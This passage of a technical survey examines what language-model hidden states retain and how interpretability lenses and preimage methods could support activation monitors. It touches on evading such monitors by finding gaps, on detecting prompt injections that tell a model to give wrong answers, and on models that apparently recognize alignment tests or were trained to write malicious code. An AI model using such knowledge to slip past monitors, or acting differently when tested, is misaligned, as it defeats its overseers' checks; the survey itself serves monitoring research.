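However, measured complexity can fall without the states losing information. The estimator subtracts the spread among states with the same label. If training makes the state at "bomb" depend more on earlier sentences, the states at "bomb" spread out and the measured complexity falls, even though they contain more information about the context. The team's comparison of model sizes is consistent with this interpretation, since more of the information in the 1-billion-parameter model was about the current token, and less was about the context, than in the larger models.

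The 32-billion-parameter model went through the same two phases as the 7-billion one. The smallest model completed the first phase, then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the line. Conklin and colleagues conclude that small models have difficulty compressing, but size alone doesn't explain their results for Pythia, an older family. Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while its 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. The amount of training data relative to model size therefore seems to matter too.

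### What the estimates predict

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 open models from six families with the models' average scores on six benchmarks. The first three rows of the table use one-token labels.

| Estimate | Correlation with benchmark performance |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

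The highest correlation is for preference information, which is not a measure of compression. To measure it, the researchers took prompts with two responses each, one that raters preferred and one they rejected, and used "preferred" and "rejected" as the labels in step 6. The estimate is high when the two kinds of response tend to produce states in different directions. Preferred responses in this data are often more relevant or more accurate, so a model that represents accuracy well would score highly on both this measure and the benchmarks. The ratio in the third row predicted scores in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not in instruction following, where its correlation was 0.07.

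Models in the same family share much of their design and training data, so the 47 models are not 47 independent tests. The correlations also can't show that compression improves performance.

The averaging in step 5 is a greater limitation for someone choosing a layer to monitor, because the average would not change if the first half of a model's layers gained as much information as the second half lost. The labels are also too short to include a word 400 tokens earlier that makes a request dangerous, so neither complexity nor expressivity directly shows whether the state still reflects that word.

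### Estimates for single layers

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, recorded the states of Llama 3.2-1B on about 262,000 passages, at the 1st, 2nd, 4th and so on up to the 1,024th token. They trained a separate network for each layer and position to convert a state into a string of zeros and ones and then rebuild the state from that string. Training also penalized unnecessary entropy in the strings. The entropy of the strings estimates the number of bits needed to reconstruct the states approximately.

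In every layer, this entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. In deeper layers, it was higher and levelled off after more tokens. It can rise with depth because each measurement covers a single position, and attention can add information to that position.

The plateau indicates that once a passage is long enough, further text no longer adds to the variety of states at the resolution of the binary strings. Cho and colleagues make a stronger claim, comparing each layer to a channel with a fixed bandwidth that discards or distorts whatever exceeds it. But an early word could still shift the state by an amount too small for the reconstruction to reproduce, and a monitor that reads only the last-token state would have to detect that shift.

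They also gave the model sentiment-classification prompts with varying numbers of worked examples. Entropy at the position where the answer would appear fell as examples were added, even though the prompt got longer. They interpret this as the model removing information that the task doesn't need. The drop could equally come from clustering, with the examples drawing the states towards a few possible answers. Either way, a safety-relevant detail unrelated to the task might be harder to read at that position, though they did not test this.

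Other layerwise estimates differ on whether information about the input rises or falls with depth. In *Model Inversion in Split Learning for Personalized LLMs*, Shu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models split so that a user's device runs the first layers and a server runs the rest. They grouped the states into bins and found that the estimated information about the input did not fall steadily with depth. A binned estimate can rise from one layer to the next, even though the exact information in the full set of states cannot, because a layer can move two states from the same bin into different bins.

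Their text reconstruction attack had similarly uneven results across blocks, scoring 0.72 on the output of block 1, 0.62 on block 20 and 0.75 on block 45. It scored only 0.12 to 0.14 on the output of the feed-forward step alone. This fits the earlier account of the residual stream, in which a component can discard most of the information in its input without the model losing that information.

*Exploring Information Processing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports a steadier decline, with information about the input falling between layers 12 and 28 while information about the emotion in a dialogue rose. But the researchers first projected the states onto directions representing emotions, which removes almost everything else, so the decline is weak evidence about the full states.

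Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025), in *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, found a fitting phase followed by compression in several small language models. Their training objective first rewards information about the input, then gradually shifts the reward to information about the target. This partly builds the two phases into the method, so the result is weak evidence that ordinary training produces them.

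Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine image networks. In seven of them, the share of variance recovered fell from nearly 100% in the first layer that combines neighbouring pixels to between 10% and 40% in the last. But how much a layer compressed its input predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. When a layer expanded its input, that input remained almost perfectly recoverable at any depth. The residual stream of a language model has the same width throughout, so there is less reason to expect a steady loss from one block to the next.

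### Lossless and lossy at the same time

The toy model with two clusters is injective but compressed to 1 bit at a bin width of 2. Language models can likewise be both lossless under the injectivity theorem and lossy under the soft entropy measure of Conklin and colleagues, because the theorem concerns whether any two states are exactly equal, while soft entropy depends on how the states spread around 100 reference directions.

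*TokDrift* (2025) compares real models' hidden states for code before and after changes to names or spacing that alter the tokens but not what the program does. The two versions had almost unrelated states in the input layer, but their similarity rose in later layers and then stabilized. Very similar states are still distinct, so this rise in similarity is compression only at a coarse resolution.

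The conflict is real only if "lossy" means that a model keeps only what helps it predict. Conklin and colleagues come close to this view when they describe models as "retaining only information in their training data relevant to their objective(s)". The quick-brown-fox experiment counts against this view, because the last-token states still differed even though the openings were irrelevant to predicting "dog". *What do your logits know?* (2026) similarly notes that training isn't guaranteed to reach an optimal bottleneck, and that late layers still contain very rich information.

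A coarse estimate can still be useful to a monitor's developer. Distinctions that survive coarse binning involve large differences between states, so they should also survive rounding, noise and a simple readout. But a sensitive monitor may detect a distinction that the estimate misses, as the threshold of 5.025 does in the toy model. That monitor needs precise storage, because rounding the toy states to one decimal place would merge all four prompts about bombs.

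## Which differences between inputs an activation keeps

Two activations can carry the same number of bits about a prompt but preserve different distinctions. One bit could separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, or prompts that end in a question mark from those that don't. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifying what an activation encodes by collecting the inputs that produce nearly the same activation and looking at what they have in common. If an activation barely changes between "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog", but changes a lot when the subject is someone else, it encodes that the subject is John and little more.

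### Inputs that give nearly the same activation

Let f(x) be the activation that input x produces at one site in the model, such as the output of a particular attention head, and let z be the activation of the input under study. The threshold preimage is

*B = { x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε }*

where D is a measure of distance and ε is the tolerance. In several experiments, D is the ordinary distance divided by the length of z, so ε = 0.1 admits activations that differ from z by up to 10% of its length. In the earlier toy model with four prompts, "defuse a bomb" is within this tolerance of "build a bomb", while "fix a bike" is not. The two inputs in the preimage share "a bomb" but not the verb. SipIt looks for the one prompt that matches exactly, whereas this method learns from the near matches.

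Huang and colleagues can't test every possible input, so they train a second transformer, the decoder, to reconstruct an input from its activation. To get varied samples, they add noise to the activation and sample less likely tokens more often. They then run every sample through the original model and measure how far its activation is from z, which keeps the decoder's errors out of the preimage.

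This check can't reveal inputs that the decoder never generates. If the decoder rarely wrote harmless prompts, a mixed preimage could look entirely harmful. According to *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026), what a trained decoder recovers depends on its design and training data as well as on the activation. Huang and colleagues tested for such gaps in a model that adds three-digit numbers, where they could list all 810,000 possible inputs. For eight randomly chosen activations, the decoder didn't assign an unusually low probability to any input in the preimage. Ordinary text has too many possible inputs for the same exhaustive test.

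### What the threshold changes

The researcher's choice of ε affects the conclusion. For several sums, the table shows how far the output of one attention head in the addition model, measured at the equals sign, is from its output for 550 + 737.

| Sum | Distance | Hundreds digits |
|---|---|---|
| 539 + 709 | 0.000 | 5 and 7 |
| 710 + 571 | 0.009 | 7 and 5 |
| 570 + 691 | 0.073 | 5 and 6 |
| 805 + 507 | 0.102 | 8 and 5 |

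At ε = 0.005, the sampled inputs all have 5 as the hundreds digit of the first number and 7 as the hundreds digit of the second. At 0.05, the hundreds digits are 5 and 7 in either order. At 0.12, the inputs share only a 5 as one of the two hundreds digits. These descriptions are compatible, but the ones at larger thresholds ignore more detail. The tens and ones digits make almost no difference at any of these thresholds.

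The inputs with the nearest activations can suggest a distinction that the model barely uses. At the plus sign in "982 + 347", the inputs with the closest states all began with 98, which suggests that the state encodes the first two digits. But no two inputs in the set produced states more than 0.0184 apart at that site, so any threshold above that puts every input in the preimage. When Huang and colleagues replaced the state with its average over the test set, the model's predictions hardly changed, so it makes almost no use of the slight differences between states when it computes the answer.

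### A count sharpens and a letter drops out

Huang and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, to count letters. For example, it should predict 8 after "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", because "v" occurs eight times before the bar. The model was right on 99.53% of test strings. They examined the model with ε = 0.1.

In one string, the letter to count was "g", which occurred three times. The first layer's attention head gathers information about the earlier occurrences at the position of the "g" after the bar. Just before the feed-forward step, every sample in that position's preimage also had "g" as the letter to count, but some strings with four occurrences were closer to the original than another string with three. The feed-forward step moved strings with different counts further apart, so that only strings with exactly three occurrences remained in the preimage.

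In the second layer, the head at the colon copies information from the letter's position. Every input in the preimage of its output still had the same count, but the letter could now be "c" or "m" as well as "g". The model no longer needs the letter to give its answer.

The activation keeps a faint trace of the letter. In another string, the letter was "m" and the count was five. The question in every sample within a distance of about 0.035 was about "m" or "t", and other letters appeared only further out. The preimage therefore narrows the letter down to two at ε = 0.03, but shows only the count at ε = 0.1.

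To check that the count travels along this path, they used activation patching, which means running the model on one prompt while replacing a component's output with its output from another prompt. The second prompt differed by one letter before the bar, which changed the count. Replacing either the first head's output at the target letter or the second head's output at the colon was enough to switch the model's preference to the other count. After either replacement, making the other one too had almost no further effect, as expected if the second head gets the count from the first.

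When the two prompts could also differ in length, patching showed that the model also uses position as a rough clue to the count, since longer strings tend to have higher counts. The one-letter test couldn't have detected this because it held the length fixed. Patching measures only what affects the answer, so it doesn't show that the letter is absent from the second head's output.

### Names in GPT-2

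The method also works on GPT-2 Small, a model trained on ordinary text. GPT-2 Small can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier identified 26 attention heads involved in this task and worked out their roles with specially designed experiments.

Huang and colleagues examined one of the heads that copy the answer to the final position. In a sentence where the answer was "Justin", every sample in the preimage had Justin as the recipient, while other details varied. Another head's output encoded whether the repeated name came before or after the other name, but not what either name was. At that tolerance, a monitor that read only this output could not identify the people in the sentence.

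Their readings agreed with the earlier study for 23 of the 26 heads. Two of the exceptions seemed to output the repeated name rather than its position. The third seemed to contain almost no information, but the decoder had been trained only on sentences of this type. If that head signals that a sentence is of this type, the preimage can't reveal it because every sample shares that property. Similarly, a developer who samples only chemistry questions couldn't find out whether a state encodes that the topic is chemistry.

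What a threshold means also depends on the distance measure. The GPT-2 experiments used cosine distance, which ignores vector length. With Euclidean distance relative to vector length, a threshold of 0.1 sometimes left no samples in the preimage, and reaching the same interpretation required a threshold of about 0.4.

### One component and the residual stream

In the counting model, one head's output at the colon contains little information about the letter, but that head doesn't remove this information from the residual stream at the letter's own position.

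Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes to name the dictionary form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked", from the hidden states of language models. In the middle layers, accuracy was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 from the outputs of attention heads but 0.6 to 0.9 from the residual stream. Failing to find a word in an attention output is therefore weak evidence that a monitor reading the residual stream would miss it.

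Across 25 models, the same probes identified words most accurately in early layers of the residual stream, at 0.8 to 1.0 for English, and less accurately in deeper layers. In Turkish, accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25. Accuracy for grammatical features such as tense and number stayed at about 0.9 to 1.0 for English in every layer, so the loss is selective. However, there are far more words than grammatical categories, which makes words harder to identify and could explain part of the gap.

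Li and Subramani also gave each word form a random label and trained probes to predict it. These probes did almost as well as those trained on the real labels, so the high early accuracy doesn't show that the model groups "walk" with "walked". But a probe can learn random labels only by recognizing the words, so the result still supports the narrower claim that the words can be read from the activations.

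### How long the token stays readable

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested whether a hidden state in BERT, an older bidirectional model, still identifies the token at its position. They used 21,723 tokens from 408 examples. For each layer, they trained a linear map from hidden states back to input embeddings, then chose the token in the same example whose embedding was nearest to the map's output. This recovered 93% of tokens even from the last of the 12 layers. The task was fairly easy, since each example contained only 26 to 92 tokens to choose from.

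They also estimated how much each input token contributed to each state by measuring how sensitive the state was to small changes in that token's embedding. The token at the state's own position contributed a median of 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. A token can therefore be easy to identify from a state even when it contributes only a small share of that state.

In the Llama models, some tokens become hard to read much sooner. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe used the hidden state at one position to predict either the token at that position, one of the three tokens before it, or the token after it. The probes were trained on 428,000 tokens of varied text and chose from the whole vocabulary.

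Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into four tokens: "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". At the last token of words split this way, and of names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy in identifying the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Other tokens showed no comparable drop. Feucht and colleagues call this effect "erasure" and suggest that the model replaces the separate pieces with a representation of the whole word or name.

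Training the probes on too few names probably didn't cause the drop, because the first and middle tokens of names didn't show the same sharp drop, and the word sequences in both test groups were about equally common in the training text. When a name was a single token, the probes still recovered the token before it almost perfectly. However, erasure is a poor guide to where words begin and end. When the researchers used it to search for multi-token units in Wikipedia text, only about 45% of the sequences they found in Llama-2-7b were words or names, compared with about 5% in Llama-3-8b.

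*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) supports the idea that models assemble words early. It compares pairs of artificially split words that differ only in their first token and patches the state at the last token. Patching closed 80% of the gap between the two words by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 (19% of the way through the network) for six-token words.

The model may still have the spelling after erasure. These probes test whether a linear readout can use the exact differences that the injectivity theorem concerns. The word's tokens may also remain readable at their own positions. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports that some attention heads copy individual tokens and others copy whole words. When the researchers disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. The models thus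 have a separate route for exact wording, and a monitor looking for a particular string might work better if it reads every position rather than only the last token of each word.

### When wording outweighs meaning

Readability can partly recover in later layers. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained token-identity probes on Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built to compare texts. Accuracy started high in the early layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered later and fell again near the end. Unlike Li and Subramani's probes, these mapped each state back to the model's own input embeddings, so the two sets of curves don't measure quite the same thing.

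They also compared a sentence about a motorcycle parked inside a building with a paraphrase in a different word order and with a version that changed "inside" to "outside". The states were often closer to the sentence with the changed word, although a state organized by meaning should be closer to the paraphrase. On these harder sentence sets, errors remained common even in the upper layers. Models trained to compare meanings handled changes of object better than changes of attribute or relation.

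The errors peaked at about the depth where a linear probe was least accurate at identifying tokens. Shared wording can evidently make states similar even when a probe identifies the words poorly. A request's threshold preimage may therefore include a near-copy with one decisive word changed but exclude a paraphrase.

### Preimages that mix harmful and harmless prompts

The addition model can make mistakes when an activation merges inputs that need different answers. The answer to 152 + 149 starts with 3 because a carry passes from the ones to the tens and then to the hundreds, while the answer to 152 + 141 starts with 2. Huang and colleagues found that the model doesn't consistently bring the carry from the ones place to the position where it predicts the first digit. The model got 98.01% of test sums right, and all its mistakes came from this failure.

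A developer could look for the same kind of gap in a monitor by taking the state of a harmful prompt and sampling its preimage. If the preimage also contains harmless prompts, any monitor at this site that treats states within the tolerance ε of the original as the same must either miss the harmful prompt or flag the harmless ones.

A more sensitive monitor might separate two inputs even when their activations are close. Suppose a harmful prompt has the state (100, 0.5) and a harmless one has (100, −0.5). Their relative distance is only 0.01, but a probe that uses only the second number separates them. For a linear probe with weights w, the scores of two states a distance r apart can differ by at most ‖w‖r. A probe with large enough weights can turn a tiny distance into a clear difference in score, but it amplifies rounding errors and noise in that direction by the same factor. The developer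 should therefore set the threshold ε by the errors the monitor must withstand, not by which value gives the neatest interpretation.

Measuring distance in only part of the state would also reveal the difference in the second number. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) learned a rotation that divides the state into parts that are as independent as possible, then applied InversionView to each part. They tested the division on GPT-2 Small by changing one piece of information, such as the previous token, and patching each part in turn. Their division averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random one, on a scale where 0 means the effect is spread evenly over the parts and values near 1 mean it is concentrated in one.

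Finding a mixed preimage is stronger evidence than failing to find one. Each sample has passed through the original model, so a single harmless prompt inside the preimage proves the overlap exists. If the preimage contains only harmful samples, that may just reflect which prompts the decoder tends to generate, and someone trying to evade the monitor could search for exceptions that the decoder missed. Huang and colleagues tested the method only on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, on narrow tasks where they could train the decoder on relevant inputs. A monitor for open-ended conversations would need a decoder that can generate a much wider range of prompts.

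## What the logit lens, tuned lens and Jacobian lens show and leave out

InversionView describes a state by finding other inputs that produce nearly the same one, which requires a decoder trained for the task. A lens instead takes a state from an earlier layer and applies the model's own output matrix, which normally turns the last hidden state into one score per vocabulary token. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the state. If a model is about to say how many legs a spider has, the top token at a middle layer might be "spider", even if that word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

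People can read such a list directly, which makes it attractive for monitoring. But five or ten words can't describe everything in a state with thousands of entries. A longer list will recover information that was left out only because its words ranked too low, but no analysis of the scores can recover information that the matrix removed.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in a blog post about GPT-2. A model's last state is the sum of its state at layer ℓ, written h_ℓ, and whatever the later layers add. The logit lens skips those later additions and treats h_ℓ as the last state:

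*logit lens(h_ℓ) = W · norm(h_ℓ)*

Here norm is the model's final normalization step and W is the output matrix. Applying softmax gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer ℓ. In GPT-2, this prediction moves fairly steadily towards the final one from layer to layer.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) found the logit lens much less reliable on other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read, which is rarely a plausible next token.

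They also tested the logit lens for bias by averaging each token's probability over a large sample of text. An unbiased lens would give the same averages as the final layer. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's averages differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. By the same measure, the final layers of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits. The logit lens may therefore rank a word highly because it is biased towards that word, not because of the prompt.

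### Where the information goes

Suppose a model's vocabulary contains only "Yes", "No" and "bomb", and each state has two numbers. In the last layer, the first number encodes the answer to a question, and the second encodes whether the prompt mentioned a bomb. The score for "Yes" is the first number, the score for "No" is its negative, and the score for "bomb" is one hundredth of the second number. An earlier layer stores these numbers in reverse order. The table compares two prompts to which the model answers "Yes" and leaves out normalization.

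| Bomb mentioned? | Last state | Scores for Yes, No, bomb | Earlier state | Logit lens scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (3, 2) | 3, −3, 0.02 | (2, 3) | 2, −2, 0.03 |
| no | (3, −2) | 3, −3, −0.02 | (−2, 3) | −2, 2, 0.03 |

The complete list of scores loses nothing here, because anyone who knows the matrix can work out both numbers from the three scores, in either layer. The same holds for real models, where the scores supply far more linear equations than the state has entries, which is also why the inversion attack of Nazir and colleagues was possible. If no column of the output matrix is a linear combination of the others (full column rank), the scores determine everything about the state except what normalization removes.

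In practice, a lens can also lose information when the matrix gives a direction very little weight, as it does with the second number in the last layer. The two last states in the table are 4 apart, but their scores differ by only 0.04, so rounding the scores to one decimal place would merge them. In general, if a step of length 1 in some direction moves the scores by σ, two states that differ by δ in that direction have scores that differ by σδ.

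A lens also gives a wrong reading of a state whose coordinates don't match those of the last layer. In the second row, the logit lens ranks "No" first, although the model goes on to answer "Yes", because the lens decodes the number about the bomb as if it were the number about the answer.

The largest loss usually comes from keeping only the top few tokens. With correct coordinates, the top token is "Yes" for both prompts, and the list contains no sign of the bomb. This loss is the easiest to avoid, because the lens already computes scores for the other tokens.

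### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues found that coordinates do drift between layers. They compared the covariance of hidden states across the layers of Pythia 12B, which shows which entries vary and which vary together. After they removed two entries with extreme values, the covariance changed gradually with depth, so distant layers differed the most. To correct for this drift, the tuned lens adjusts each state before applying the output matrix:

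*tuned lens(h_ℓ) = W · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)*

Each layer has its own square matrix A_ℓ, which converts that layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. The vector b_ℓ represents the average of what later layers add, which the logit lens sets to zero. The researchers froze the model and trained A_ℓ and b_ℓ on about 65 million tokens to make the lens's prediction match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

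The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens in GPT-Neo-2.7B. It also had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted the text better, in every model family tested, with models of up to 20 billion parameters. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked as well or nearly as well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

The training goal also limits what the lens preserves. In the toy model, the tuned lens would learn to swap the two numbers back. But since the number about the bomb hardly affects the output, a matrix that replaced it with zero would achieve almost the same training loss. The lens would then produce the same full list of scores for both prompts. The guarantee about complete scores doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the output matrix, and the learned matrix in front of it may not be invertible.

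Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens uses the same directions as the model by erasing directions from the state one at a time. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. But erasing the directions that mattered least to the lens still changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits each, so the model is sensitive to some differences that barely affect the lens.

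They also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injection, in which text inserted by an attacker overrides the user's instructions. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine datasets, with and without an added instruction to print a wrong answer, and recorded the lens's log-probability for every answer option at every layer. They then trained two standard outlier detectors on normal prompts only and used them to flag prompts whose log-probabilities changed across layers in unusual ways.

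They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked prompt above a random normal one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The tuned lens scored 1 or close to it on five datasets and generally beat the logit lens. But a simpler method, which measured how far the complete middle-layer state lay from normal states, scored 1.00 on six. On one of those six, MC TACO, the better of the two tuned lens detectors scored 0.74, so the scores for a handful of answer options were missing much of the separation present in the complete state. On ARC-Challenge, the lens scored 0.81 and the complete state 0.57, so keeping more information didn't always produce a better detector.

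### Layers that a lens cannot read

Both lenses often give meaningless lists in early layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested whether the missing answers were also absent from the model's internal state, using prompts such as "2 + 5 =" and "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". It compared the logit lens with a small neural network that adds a learned correction to the state before applying the same output matrix. At layer 18 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, the network ranked the correct answer to arithmetic problems first 88% of the time, while the logit lens never did. For sequences such as the days of the week, the network was right 91% of the time at layer 5, and the lens was never right.

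The network could have computed the answer itself from information in the state, so its success doesn't mean that the model had already done so. For example, the network can learn to output "Thursday" when the state encodes "Wednesday", which probably explains why it got more than half the sequences right as early as layer 1. But the state must have contained the information needed for the answer, and the logit lens showed none of it.

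Switching to a tuned lens closed only part of the gap between the lens and the network. Answers appeared 2 to 5 layers earlier, and accuracy on geography questions at layer 22 rose from 26% to 70%. Billa concludes that the model encodes some answers nonlinearly at these depths, which is possible. But a linear probe he trained classified prompts with more than 93% accuracy in every layer, so at least part of the information was linearly readable, in directions that the output matrix barely uses.

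The tuned lens was also worse than the logit lens for predicting where steering would work. Billa used each lens to choose a layer at which to add a steering vector for a particular answer. The layer chosen with the logit lens was the best, or almost as good, for four of five types of prompt. The layer chosen with the tuned lens was that good only for geography, and for arithmetic, adding the vector there slightly reduced the probability of the intended answer. Billa attributes the tuned lens's worse results to its learned correction, which the model doesn't apply to the added vector.

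Changing what a state is compared with can make it readable without any training. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) studied 15 vision-language models, which convert patches of an image into vectors and process them alongside text. They stored a language model's states for the words in nearly three million image captions, then described each image patch by the words whose stored states were most similar to its own. Averaged over models and layers, this method gave a meaningful description for 68% of patches, compared with 24% for the logit lens.

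GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions were meaningful, and its judgements agreed substantially with those of the researchers. A description counted as meaningful if one of its five words was suitable, even if that word referred to something elsewhere in the image. This criterion was lenient, but it was equally lenient for every method, so it doesn't explain why the logit lens did so much worse. Many states that looked empty through the logit lens contained recognizable content.

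Unreadable lens output from an early layer is therefore not evidence that information is missing. Li and Subramani's probes, described earlier, identified English words most accurately in the layers where lenses tend to fail.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed a lens to show concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it is about to say them. It estimates which words would become more likely if the state changed slightly. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. It shows how much each entry of the final-layer state moves when an entry of the state at layer ℓ moves by a tiny amount. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts, over each position t and over every position t′ from t onwards:

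*J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t*

*Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)*

If J_ℓ left every state unchanged, the Jacobian lens would be the same as the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, a word can score highly long before the model outputs it.

The tuned lens also multiplies the state by a matrix, but its matrix comes from correlations. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", training a lens to match the output rewards predicting "8" as early as possible, even if the model has only computed "spider". Gurnee and colleagues found that on prompts like this, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output and miss the intermediate step, and they consider it less useful than the logit lens for finding such steps. The Jacobian lens measures the average effect of a small push over many contexts, few of which involve counting legs,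 so a push towards "spider" mainly raises the score of "spider". Barez and colleagues repeat the criticism of the tuned lens in their survey, but they cite the same experiments and add no independent evidence.

### Changing what the Jacobian lens reads

Each row of W · J_ℓ is a direction in the state associated with one vocabulary token. To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly a state pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, the swap changed the top answer as intended in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

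Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the concept swap had worked only because the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. For the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens also ranked 21 highest, then 42, then 49 as the layers progressed.

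To find out how much of a concept's representation lies along these directions, the researchers located each concept without the lens, by averaging the model's states on prompts that implied it. They then split this average into a part built from 25 token directions, which the lens can show, and a remainder. For these questions, the first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the change from spreading back into the token directions.

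The lens is much less informative about tasks the model performs routinely. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue passages with lines of roughly equal width. The model broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, yet almost no numbers appeared near the top of the lens. When the researchers asked the model how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared at many positions. In one example, swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the reported count from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

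A concept can also appear in the lens without affecting the model's output on the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name the language as French, but when the task was to continue the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

A monitor that reads the top words could therefore miss dangerous information that influences a model's behaviour, if the model handles that information as routinely as it handles line lengths. A word that appears among the top words may also be unrelated to what the model does next.

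### How much of the state the Jacobian lens covers

Gurnee and colleagues report that the token directions active at any one time explain at most 10% of the variance in a state, beyond what random directions would explain. The figure is low because they allowed only a few directions at a time, about 25 in a typical middle-layer state. The lens's matrix doesn't necessarily destroy the rest, because the token directions outnumber the entries in the state and may together span the whole space. Most of what the lens leaves out is therefore missing from the short list of words but may still be present in the complete scores.

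In the early layers, the token directions vary along only a small fraction of the state's dimensions, so most differences between states barely change even the complete scores. The lens shows readable concepts from about 38% to about 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5, and after that it mostly shows the next token. The researchers leave open whether the early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or whether they contain such content and the lens fails to show it.

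Describing a state with single tokens has other limits. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism". A tokenizer may split the word into pieces, and a reader who sees only "photo" can't tell which concept is present. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are related. Gurnee and colleagues report that they can't make sense of some lists and haven't measured how often this happens.

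One average over 1,000 prompts also only roughly approximates the many nonlinear steps that follow a state, so the lens will miss some concepts and show others that play no part in the current prompt. These errors matter more when researchers alter a state than when they read it. If a direction only partly matches a concept, removing that direction leaves some of the concept behind, and pushing harder along it also disturbs unrelated parts of the state.

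In alignment tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggest that the model had recognized the test. Removing the directions for these words could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. This is consistent with the model having silently recognized the test. But removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write the word, and what a model writes early in a response affects what it does later, so suppressing the words might explain some of the change. The lens also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. Such words are better treated as leads to investigate than as detections until someone measures how often they appear in harmless cases.

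### Reading a picture from a yes-or-no answer

*What do your logits know?*, a study from Apple, measured how much information survives at each step between a hidden state and a one-word answer. The researchers showed images to three vision-language models and asked questions such as "Is there a gray sphere in the image? Reply in one word". They then trained probes, mostly linear, to predict other facts about the image from the hidden states, from tuned lens trajectories or from the scores for the first word of the answer. An ideal information bottleneck would keep only the information that determines the answer.

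The main images were 2,400 computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects, which the team also blurred or corrupted with noise. In 84% of the questions, the description of the object left out at least two of its colour, size and material. No question asked about the background objects. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. L is the number of layers, which is between 33 and 41 in these models. The first two columns of figures give accuracy averaged over the possible colours or sizes, and the last gives the average error in the number of background objects.

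| What the probe reads | Object's colour | Object's size | Error in background count |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| hidden state at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| tuned lens scores for "Yes" and "No" at every layer | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| final scores for "Yes" and "No" | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| final scores for all variants of "Yes" and "No" | 0.36 | 0.65 | 1.67 |
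| 2L final scores | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| 15L final scores | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

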